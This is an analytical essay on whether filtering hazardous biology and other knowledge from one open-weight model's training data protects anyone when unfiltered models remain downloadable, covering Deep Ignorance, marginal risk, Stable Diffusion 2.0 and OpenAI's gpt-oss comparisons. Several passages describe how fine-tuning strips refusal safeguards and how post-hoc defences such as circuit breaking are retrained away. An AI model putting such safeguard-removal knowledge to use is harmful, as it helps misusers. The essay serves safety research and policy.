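# Filtering hazardous knowledge from one open-weight model when unfiltered models are already available

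## What filtering does to a single model, and why other models raise a doubt

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a hazardous subject from the text used to train an AI model, so that the model never learns the subject. Some developers filter out material on biological and chemical weapons and on hacking. The practice matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and modify, because a developer cannot recall such a model and few safeguards keep working once someone else is running it. But developers don't control what others publish, and someone who finds that one open-weight model lacks knowledge of a subject can download another. Whether filtering a single model protects anyone therefore depends partly on how well filtering works and partly on what other models are available.

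### Why refusals protect little once the weights are public

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the developer runs a huge body of mostly web text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Large models are now pretrained on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In learning to predict this text, the model also learns facts about subjects such as geography, enzymes or French verbs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that removing it afterwards is hard.

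Fine-tuning is a later stage of training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can back up refusals by screening what users type and what the model returns, closing accounts, and withdrawing a model that causes problems. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. OpenAI can't withdraw downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, and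 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, counts that as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a takedown doesn't remove the copies people already have.

Refusal training protects open-weight models poorly because it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. A few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo the safeguards that developers add by fine-tuning, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of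 open-weight models, points out that one competent team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered a model's training data

Filtering is meant to make refusals unnecessary. EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains and publishes open models, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. The most detailed public test of the idea is in the accompanying paper, also called *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Google, OpenAI and Meta had already mentioned filtering their own data, but had not published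 what they removed, how much, or what difference it made.

The team used a proxy benchmark rather than real weapons information. The benchmark, WMDP-Bio, tests harmless knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge. It has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, on topics such as virology and laboratory technique. Its makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers that contain the kind of knowledge the questions test, and the team used those papers to decide what to filter for.

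The first stage of the filter is a keyword list. The team had a language model extract specialised terms from about 15,000 of the papers, checked the terms for relevance, and kept the 6,178 that appeared often enough in the target papers relative to general biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms, including about 410 million in the main dataset. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks. This cleared about 92% of the collection using almost no compute.

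On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the target papers, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. The team therefore used a second stage, a small classifier (a model that only sorts text into categories), trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents to check the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. Even with the classifier used throughout, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

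The team's strong filter leaves out the classifier and discards every document the keyword list flags, which removes 8.42% of documents in the main training run and 9.36% in a shorter final run on higher-quality text. The weak filter works the same way in the main run but uses the classifier in the final run, where it removes 4.96%. Rathi and Radford (2026), in the later paper *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page with one hazardous passage need not be discarded entirely.

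O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They kept the design and settings the same and changed only the data, so any difference between the models comes from the filter.

Models can do well on multiple-choice tests without the knowledge being tested. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also built a completion version of the test, in which the model is given one answer at a time and the answer it rates likeliest counts as its choice.

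| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy benchmark, completion form | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Proxy benchmark, multiple choice without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests, MMLU included | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

On the completion form, the strongly filtered model scores at chance, and its general ability is almost intact. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so there was little measurable knowledge to remove. On multiple choice, the filtered models stay about 10 points above chance, though some of that margin may come from skill at taking tests. The team also tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to the question format. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents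 raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, leaving the gap unchanged.

### How well the ignorance lasts

A safeguard on an open-weight model also has to withstand retraining by someone trying to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the benchmark's own papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Scores on the proxy benchmark rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. The team also tested an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of a hazardous topic. The effect of circuit breaking disappeared early in the same retraining. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text undid it, while the filtered models' scores did not change when they were retrained on that text.

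The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the claim, based on this result, that filtering resists such retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards. The ratio makes filtering look somewhat stronger than it is, because those defences are so weak. O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount" and expect a shortage of good training text to hold an attacker back more than a shortage of computing power. EleutherAI describes the effect as resistance rather than robustness, and hopes that it will be enough against people who lack such text.

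In the later paper *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. They found that about 100,000 tokens of medical retraining brought the filtered models level with unfiltered ones. Their models were smaller than those in the earlier experiment, and they measured how well the models predict medical prose rather than how well they answer expert questions. The two results do not contradict each other, but the second makes it hard to treat 300 million tokens as a general figure.

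Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies. The *Deep Ignorance* team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little in this case, because a person who can find the right paper could read it. That seems right for looking things up, but it is less convincing for someone who can find a technical paper and cannot understand it. The test does not cover that case, because the team designed its questions to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract.

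The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and had not been trained as chatbots. Quiz questions do not measure uplift, which is how much access to a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They write that, on the evidence so far, filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering but works poorly for niche topics and for tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking remains an open question because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss.

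With those reservations, specialists favour filtering. Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences open weights now have, reasoning that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. The UK AI Security Institute names it as one of the two most important techniques in the field, along with audits that have full access to the model. Both judgements concern filtering's effect on the filtered model.

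### Marginal risk and the objection

The doubt about filtering only one model rests on the concept of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought into this debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already make possible. An open model adds no marginal risk by reciting facts about a pathogen that are also on Wikipedia. To apply the concept, an assessor first specifies the threat and who is behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor then asks how much risk open models add, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against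 these steps and found six of them incomplete. The measure does not always favour release, since they judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

Their question was about open models as a class. A developer about to publish one model has the narrower question of what that release adds to the open models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes existing models, along with other technologies, in its baseline. Tse and colleagues conclude that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

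Both documents also warn that increases which look acceptable one at a time can add up over successive releases. This can happen when each developer compares its new model with the best one already out, finds only a small difference and releases the model, which raises the baseline for the next developer.

The objection to filtering only one model applies the same reasoning to the safeguard. Suppose a would-be misuser can download any of *n* open-weight models at a given date, and model *i* gives that person an amount of help *h<sub>i</sub>* with some harmful task. Someone who chooses freely gets the largest value, max(*h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *h<sub>n</sub>*). Filtering model *j* lowers *h<sub>j</sub>*, but it lowers the maximum only if model *j* gave more help than every other model. Otherwise, the misuser can get just as much help as before, however good the filter is and however well it resists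 tampering. Nobody has to retrain the knowledge into the filtered model when another model of the same strength never lost it.

*Deep Ignorance* released its unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones, and notes in its statement on risks that the released models are weaker than open-weight models of similar size already in circulation. On the multiple-choice test without the guessable questions, its unfiltered model scored about 43%, while six popular open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 52% and 65%. Someone blocked by the filter could therefore learn more from any of those six models than the filter had removed.

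Filtering also has modest drawbacks. The strong filter removed many harmless documents and lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly two points, and biologists doing legitimate work get a less useful model. If filtering has no benefit, even modest drawbacks are too much. Waiting does not help either, because the existing unfiltered models will remain available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight models as spreading across borders and resisting "single-developer control", which is the kind of control a developer attempts by filtering alone.

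The argument is valid, so anyone who defends filtering by a single developer has to reject one of its premises. One premise is that misusers always move to the most helpful model, without expense, effort or error. The reply from imperfect substitution is that real people choose models for other reasons, make mistakes and give up, so a gap in a popular model stops some of them even when a better model exists. A second premise is that the pool will always contain an equally capable model. The reply from later capability jumps is that a model that overtakes everything else available has no substitute on the day of its release, and the same knowledge may be far more useful to a misuser inside a strong model than inside a weak one. A third premise is that the contents of the pool don't depend on what this developer does. The reply from precedent is that they do, because a developer that filters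 and still ships a competitive model may change what other developers, and eventually regulators, regard as normal.

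## How misusers substitute one model for another

The objection to filtering a single model comes down to a subtraction. Give each model in the available pool, meaning the open-weight models a misuser can download, a score from 0 to 100 for how much it helps with some harmful task. Call the best rival's score *r*, the new model's score without filtering *u*, and its score with filtering *f*. If misusers always take the highest scorer, filtering the new model lowers the hazard of the pool by

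max(*r*, *u*) − max(*r*, *f*).

The scores in the table are illustrative, not measured. The filtered model gets 35 rather than 0 because it keeps its general ability and can still use hazardous text that a user supplies.

| Best rival (*r*) | New model unfiltered (*u*) | New model filtered (*f*) | Drop in the model's own score | Drop in the pool's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
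| 70 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | 35 | 45 | 20 |

In each row the filtered model scores below the rival, so filtering lowers the pool's maximum by whatever lead the new model would have had unfiltered. How far the filtered model falls below the rival makes no difference. If the rival scores 60, a weak filter that leaves the new model at 59 protects people as well as one that takes it down to 35.

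A drop of 20 points also matters more for some tasks than for others. Filtering a model that would have scored 80 changes nothing for a task that needs a score of 55, because the rival at 60 is already good enough, but it does prevent misuse for a task that needs 75. An article in Lawfare applies this reasoning to hacking. It describes a low-skilled attacker who relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The article argues that the same person could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine, because routine hacking no longer needs the strongest models.

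A single score averaged across subjects can also hide a real benefit of filtering. Suppose the new model would score 80 on virology and 40 on toxicology without filtering, while the rival scores 50 and 70. Filtering the new model lowers the best virology score available to a misuser from 80 to 50, but the averages don't show this because both are 60. To find out how much its filter helps, a developer has to compare its model with the models already available subject by subject.

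### What switching requires

The subtraction treats every misuser as someone who knows which model is best, can run it and takes the trouble to get it. Suppose instead that only a share *s* of the people who would have used the new model move to the best rival, while the others carry on with the filtered one. The average help these people get then falls by

(*u* − *f*) − *s*(*r* − *f*).

If the rival model scores 60 and the new model scores 65 unfiltered and 35 filtered, filtering lowers the average score of the model misusers end up using by 5 points if everyone switches to the rival, 17.5 if half do, and 30 if nobody does. The drop in help is larger if some people give up altogether, because they get none. Filtering a single model therefore protects more when people switch less readily.

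Filtering can instead increase the help misusers get if the rival is the stronger model. With the rival at 70 and the new model at 65 before filtering, anyone using the new model had already picked the weaker of the two, perhaps because it was better known. If the filter leads more than six in seven of them to switch to the rival, the average help they get goes up.

Misusers can't easily tell which model would help them most. Public leaderboards rank general ability, which is only a rough guide to how much a model helps with a particular harmful task. A novice may also fail to notice that the filtered model is giving bad answers, since recognising them takes some of the knowledge the novice lacks. Experts would notice, but they need less help from a model.

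Hardware is a more visible limit. *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, a blog post from Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, lists the hardware that several open-weight models need. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs in roughly 16 GB of memory, which a good home computer has, while the larger needs a data-centre chip with 80 GB. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 about a trillion, and few individuals own equipment that could run either.

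How much help a misuser can get from the best available model therefore differs from person to person. Someone with only a laptop is limited to small models, so filtering a leading small model could lower that maximum even while much stronger unfiltered models are publicly available. People can get around this limit by renting computers or paying a company to run a large open-weight model for them. Transmit Security expects most criminal use of the largest models to happen this way. Doing so reintroduces an outside party that could notice what the customer is doing.

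### Which models offenders choose

Most of the evidence on offenders' choices concerns hacking and fraud, because security companies watch the forums where people discuss them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that forum members at all skill levels wanted to run open models themselves, to avoid moderation and account bans and to keep their work private, but were mostly disappointed. They put the cost of a satisfactory set-up at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running models locally was "more of a burden than something productive" and that commercial models were still useful despite their restrictions.

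Some of the people who did install open models chose modified versions of models that were more than two years old, even though much better ones were free to download. This is evidence against the assumption that misusers always find the most capable model, and it suggests that habit and word of mouth matter a good deal.

Other reports find offenders using closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using Gemini, Google's own closed model, for research, phishing and coding. Google also found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised to criminals as an independent model, ran on commercial ones. According to Transmit Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Biology has far fewer public cases,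 but one also involves a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) opens with the previous month's disclosure that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

Each of these sources is incomplete. Google mainly observes misuse of its own product, forum mentions include idle talk, and Check Point Research warns that the most capable criminals leave few traces on forums. Reports are most likely to miss private use, because someone running a model privately leaves no record with any provider. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), by contrast, describes ready-made AI tools trained for crime as widely available to run locally in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint covers a slightly later period than Check Point, and open models improved in between, so both may be right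 about the periods they cover.

The preference for closed models counts against the idea that misusers go straight to whichever model has the fewest safeguards. But filtering another developer's open-weight model doesn't affect a person who stays with ChatGPT or Claude. It affects those who turn to open models after closed ones have blocked or banned them, and the reports contain little about which models these people choose beyond the fondness for old models. Hackers also use ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek side by side, according to a Candid.Technology article on earlier Check Point research, so a person may get more help from several models together than from the best one alone.

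### What happens when one target becomes harder

Criminologists have spent decades studying a similar question: whether offenders move to another target when a measure protects one. They call this displacement, and it is less common than most people expect. Across 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, displacement appeared in about a quarter of the observations. About as often, crime also fell among unprotected targets.

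The example closest to filtering a single model, Britain's introduction of steering column locks, is one of the exceptions. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compares the results in different countries of introducing these locks, which stop a thief from steering a parked car. In Britain, manufacturers agreed to fit them to new cars only, and all new cars had them from 1971. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles in a study sample in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, so the locks protected the cars that had them. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and total vehicle thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. West Germany had required the locks on all cars, old and new, by the middle of 1962, and vehicle thefts there were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960.

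Electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key, later followed the British pattern. According to Webster's summary of the UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity*, they had little effect at first because thieves turned to older cars, but theft fell steeply once most cars had them.

The British result is more worrying for models than for cars because downloaded models do not wear out. Britain's unprotected cars were gradually scrapped, so the share with locks rose each year even though nobody refitted the old ones. Downloaded models become outdated, but the best unfiltered model available next year will be at least as good as the best one today. AI developers also cannot copy the German solution of refitting old cars, since they cannot alter the copies that people already have.

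A German law on motorcycle helmets had a very different result. After 1980, a thief riding without a helmet was easy to spot, and most people who steal a motorcycle on impulse don't have a helmet with them. According to *Step 49*, part of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual for crime analysts, motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Over the same years, car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts rose for a while and then fell below their starting level. At most a small part of the drop in motorcycle thefts came from thieves switching to other vehicles.

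Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, who published the helmet study in 1989, attribute the result to the thief's alternatives. Stealing a car or a bicycle may not have the same mix of benefits and drawbacks as taking a motorcycle on impulse. An old car without a steering lock, by contrast, offers a thief much the same as a new one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes more generally that displacement is less likely when the alternatives are unlike the original target.

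Two open-weight models of similar size and ability are about as interchangeable as two cars are to a thief. The same software often runs both, and both are free. Anyone who notices a gap in one can try the other the same evening, so nearly everyone who persists will probably switch. The helmet case is a better guide where the only unfiltered alternative needs hardware the person lacks, or where the person is acting on a passing impulse. Webb found signs of a similar divide among car thieves. As more British cars got locks, a growing share of stolen cars was never recovered, which he reads as a fall in joyriding while professional theft continued.

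### Stable Diffusion 2.0

AI has had at least one natural experiment in which a developer filtered a new open-weight model while an unfiltered one stayed available. It involved Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn written descriptions into pictures. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), the company Runway ML released version 1.5 in October 2022. This version built on work with a research group in Munich and used computing power from Stability AI. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, an index of more than 5 billion captioned images from the web, which included pornography and, as investigators later found, images of child sexual abuse.

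Stability AI released version 2.0 the following month. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the model on a subset of LAION-5B after removing adult content with a filter made by LAION, the non-profit that created the index. The filter is a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* puts the threshold at 0.1, so the filter removed even images with a modest estimated chance of being pornographic. Stability AI pretrained the model from scratch on the remaining images, for 1.4 million steps in total.

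Many users were angry. Creative Bloq collected complaints that the company had censored and "nerfed" the model, and the argument that adults should decide for themselves what to generate. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) welcomed the better image quality but called the company's choices controversial.

The filter caused only some of the anger. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the user's description, and Willison (2022) noted that this change had stopped many old tricks for getting good pictures from working. The best known was to ask for the style of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. Users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, told them it had not and that the new encoder was responsible.

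In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company announced version 2.1 in the same post, only weeks after 2.0, to address this. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* records 220,000 further training steps with the threshold raised from 0.1 to 0.98. For a higher-resolution version, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* lists 55,000 steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one. An image rated 50% likely to be unsafe would be removed at the old threshold but kept at the new one. Stability AI said that the looser filter still removed adult content and made fewer mistakes about harmless pictures.

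A year later, the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Hadero (2023) wrote in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that newer versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful images much harder to create. But the older, unfiltered version was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to a study they covered by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. The researchers attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the filtered versions. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told the reporters that the old model was on many people's own machines and that nobody could take it back.

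In November 2024, the child-safety non-profit Thorn found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to child sexual abuse, two years after the filtered version came out. By then it was no longer on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, but other sites still offered it.

As the maximum-of-the-pool calculation predicts, people who wanted to make sexual images kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored higher for that purpose than the filtered version 2.0. The filter seems to have worked well on 2.0 but done little to reduce the abuse. It did have some value, because it kept Stability AI's newer models from making the problem worse, but offenders' images continued to improve. Thorn found that 66% of the AI-generated abuse images in its first sample, from June 2023, looked photorealistic, compared with 82.8% in a later sample.

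The filter's effect on abuse is hard to isolate in this case. Stability AI changed the filter and the text encoder at the same time, so some people would have stayed with 1.5 whatever the filter had removed. The investigators also report which model was most popular but not the share of images from each version. Nobody can observe how much worse the abuse would have been with an unfiltered 2.0.

Thorn also notes that offenders mostly favoured versions of 1.5 that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography, rather than the version Runway ML released. It therefore thinks that carefully filtering 1.5's training data would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists had been equally careful. It still regards clean training data as a basic duty of developers, partly because training on pictures of abuse harms the children in them again.

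### How far the image case applies to scientific knowledge

The image models were small enough that hardware hardly limited which one people chose. *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), a report by the IWF, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, puts the download at a couple of gigabytes, after which people could run the model offline on their own devices. The language models with the most scientific knowledge are hundreds of times larger, so the best available model for help with biology is more likely to be one that a person can't run.

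Image models are also easy to retrain. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes further training that needs only a small set of pictures and an ordinary computer, and produces small files that people share. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 of these custom models on a single forum. A model can learn a visual subject from a few examples, whereas knowledge of virology consists of many separate facts. The lowest estimate of the text needed to retrain a filtered language model is about 100,000 tokens, the length of a fair-sized book. Retraining is therefore a less attractive way around a filter in biology, so switching to another model matters more there.

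People making images can see at once whether a model has given them what they wanted, and they have communities that tell them which model to use. Someone planning a biological attack has neither advantage. A wrong instruction may look just like a right one until weeks of laboratory work have failed, and asking strangers which model is best for an attack risks attracting the police. These are reasons to expect would-be biological attackers to switch models more slowly and less accurately than the Stable Diffusion case would suggest. That expectation rests on plausibility, because no published study has followed such people from one model to another.

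An abusive image is also a harm in itself, while an answer about a pathogen is only one step towards harm, because the person still needs materials, equipment and skill. A gap in a model's knowledge might stop a project at any of several points, but the person might equally fill the gap by reading a textbook for an afternoon.

The image case may in one respect overstate how well filtering would work in science. Thorn describes two ways an image model can become able to produce abuse material. It may learn from such material directly, or it may combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from innocent pictures of children. Removing the illegal images addresses only direct learning. Stability AI also removed pornography in general, because an art tool can still be useful without it. A filter for hazardous biology has to leave most of biology in place for the model to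 be useful to doctors and students. It is unknown how much of the missing material a strong model could work out from what remains, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to settle the question.

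## What the unfiltered models already available can do

Switching to another model helps a misuser only if the other model has what the filtered one lacks. People who object to filtering a single model tend to assume that other open-weight models already have the knowledge. That could mean that these models can answer the questions on a proxy benchmark, such as the one used in *Deep Ignorance*, that they can help someone find out why a laboratory procedure failed, or that they make a beginner more likely to succeed at laboratory work. The objection holds only if they also do these things as well as the filtered model would have done without its filter. The evidence is good for benchmarks, mixed for laboratory troubleshooting and weak for beginners. The fullest evidence on whether existing models match a new one comes from OpenAI, which compared its open-weight model with others before releasing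 it.

### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model, and whether it would then be more dangerous than models people could already download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers gave this added danger, called marginal risk, more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

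OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material, using filters built for its earlier model GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets to about half their size. It then prepared a worst-case version of the finished model. It imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, specialist biology data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the worst-case version, which did not refuse requests, had extra training in biology and was better at using a web browser.

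The team compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also included a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold in biology, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" scores higher than four in five of the scientists who took the test.

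| Test | What the model has to do | Models compared with experts | Worst-case gpt-oss compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Write answers about five stages of creating a biological threat | Worst-case gpt-oss passed the experts' score of about 20% | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers about know-how that people rarely write down | All beat a strong expert's 63%, none beat the experts' consensus of 80% | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
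| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published procedure | All fell below the median expert's 42% | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished procedure | All fell below a strong expert's 36.4% | Clearly ahead of all three |

The open models of mid-2025 therefore contained a good deal of relevant biological knowledge, but were worse than experts at explaining what had gone wrong in an experiment. The format of the questions probably affected the results. On 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting in virology, every model that OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40%. Picking the right explanation from a list is easier than producing one, which a person with a failed experiment has to do.

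Biologists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, ran four more tests. The worst-case version did about as well as o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser by roughly 3 to 5 points. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio finished, so OpenAI tested those two itself. It found them competitive with the worst-case version, which meant the best rival model had improved while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release its own.

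The released version of gpt-oss had even less of a lead. When Wallace and colleagues ran it without a browser, as they had run most of the other models, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched it on most tests. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but not significantly.

This comparison understates what the rival models can do, because OpenAI gave the extra biology training only to its own model. Anyone with the budget the team assumed could have trained Kimi K2 the same way, and the lead of 3 to 5 points might then have shrunk or disappeared. Wallace and colleagues also warn that some of their scores are uncertain by several points.

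The clearest exception is TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the worst-case versions of gpt-oss beat every open rival by a statistically significant margin. The benchmark is based on procedures that scientists had used themselves and that could not be found online, so a model could not score well by remembering the answers. This suggests that the open models already available did not match gpt-oss at the task closest to real laboratory work. It is less clear that filtering could have removed this advantage, because finding a fault in an unfamiliar procedure takes reasoning and ordinary biology, which filters for hazardous material try to preserve.

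OpenAI had a stake in the result because it wanted to release the model, but it asked the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

### What halving the biology data did

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether halving gpt-oss's biology data had an effect. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that gets similar scores on general tests but was trained without halving the biology data. If halving had worked, o4-mini should have been better at biology. They gave o4-mini the same later training as gpt-oss so that neither model would refuse, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

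This fits Casper and colleagues' description of filtering in gpt-oss as ineffective, but it is weak evidence about stricter filters. If a fact appears in 200 training documents, halving the data leaves about 100, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* tested a much stricter filter on models that differed only in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways. If o4-mini were weak at biology for some other reason, the comparison would hide a real effect of halving. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the hazard filters from GPT-4o, because the halving is the only difference in biology data that Wallace and colleagues identify.

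They suggest that an attacker might gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they also list the missing documents as a limitation of the study, since restoring them might have made the worst-case version stronger.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss, but the model still scored about as well in biology as rival open models. Someone who can't get what they need from a more strictly filtered model could download gpt-oss instead, so a developer's statement that it filtered a model is not enough to rule that model out as a substitute.

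### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers have released much stronger open-weight models since August 2025. Governments track them mainly by capability lag, which is how many months one group of models is behind another in measured ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models (CAISI, 2026).

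CAISI's method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θ<sub>i</sub>*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ<sub>j</sub>*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times as high. CAISI then converts ability into time by finding an older US model with a similar score. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

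The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models only about two months older. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. In a May 2026 note, Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated that open models in general lagged by four months. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models handle dangerous biology questions, cites the note.

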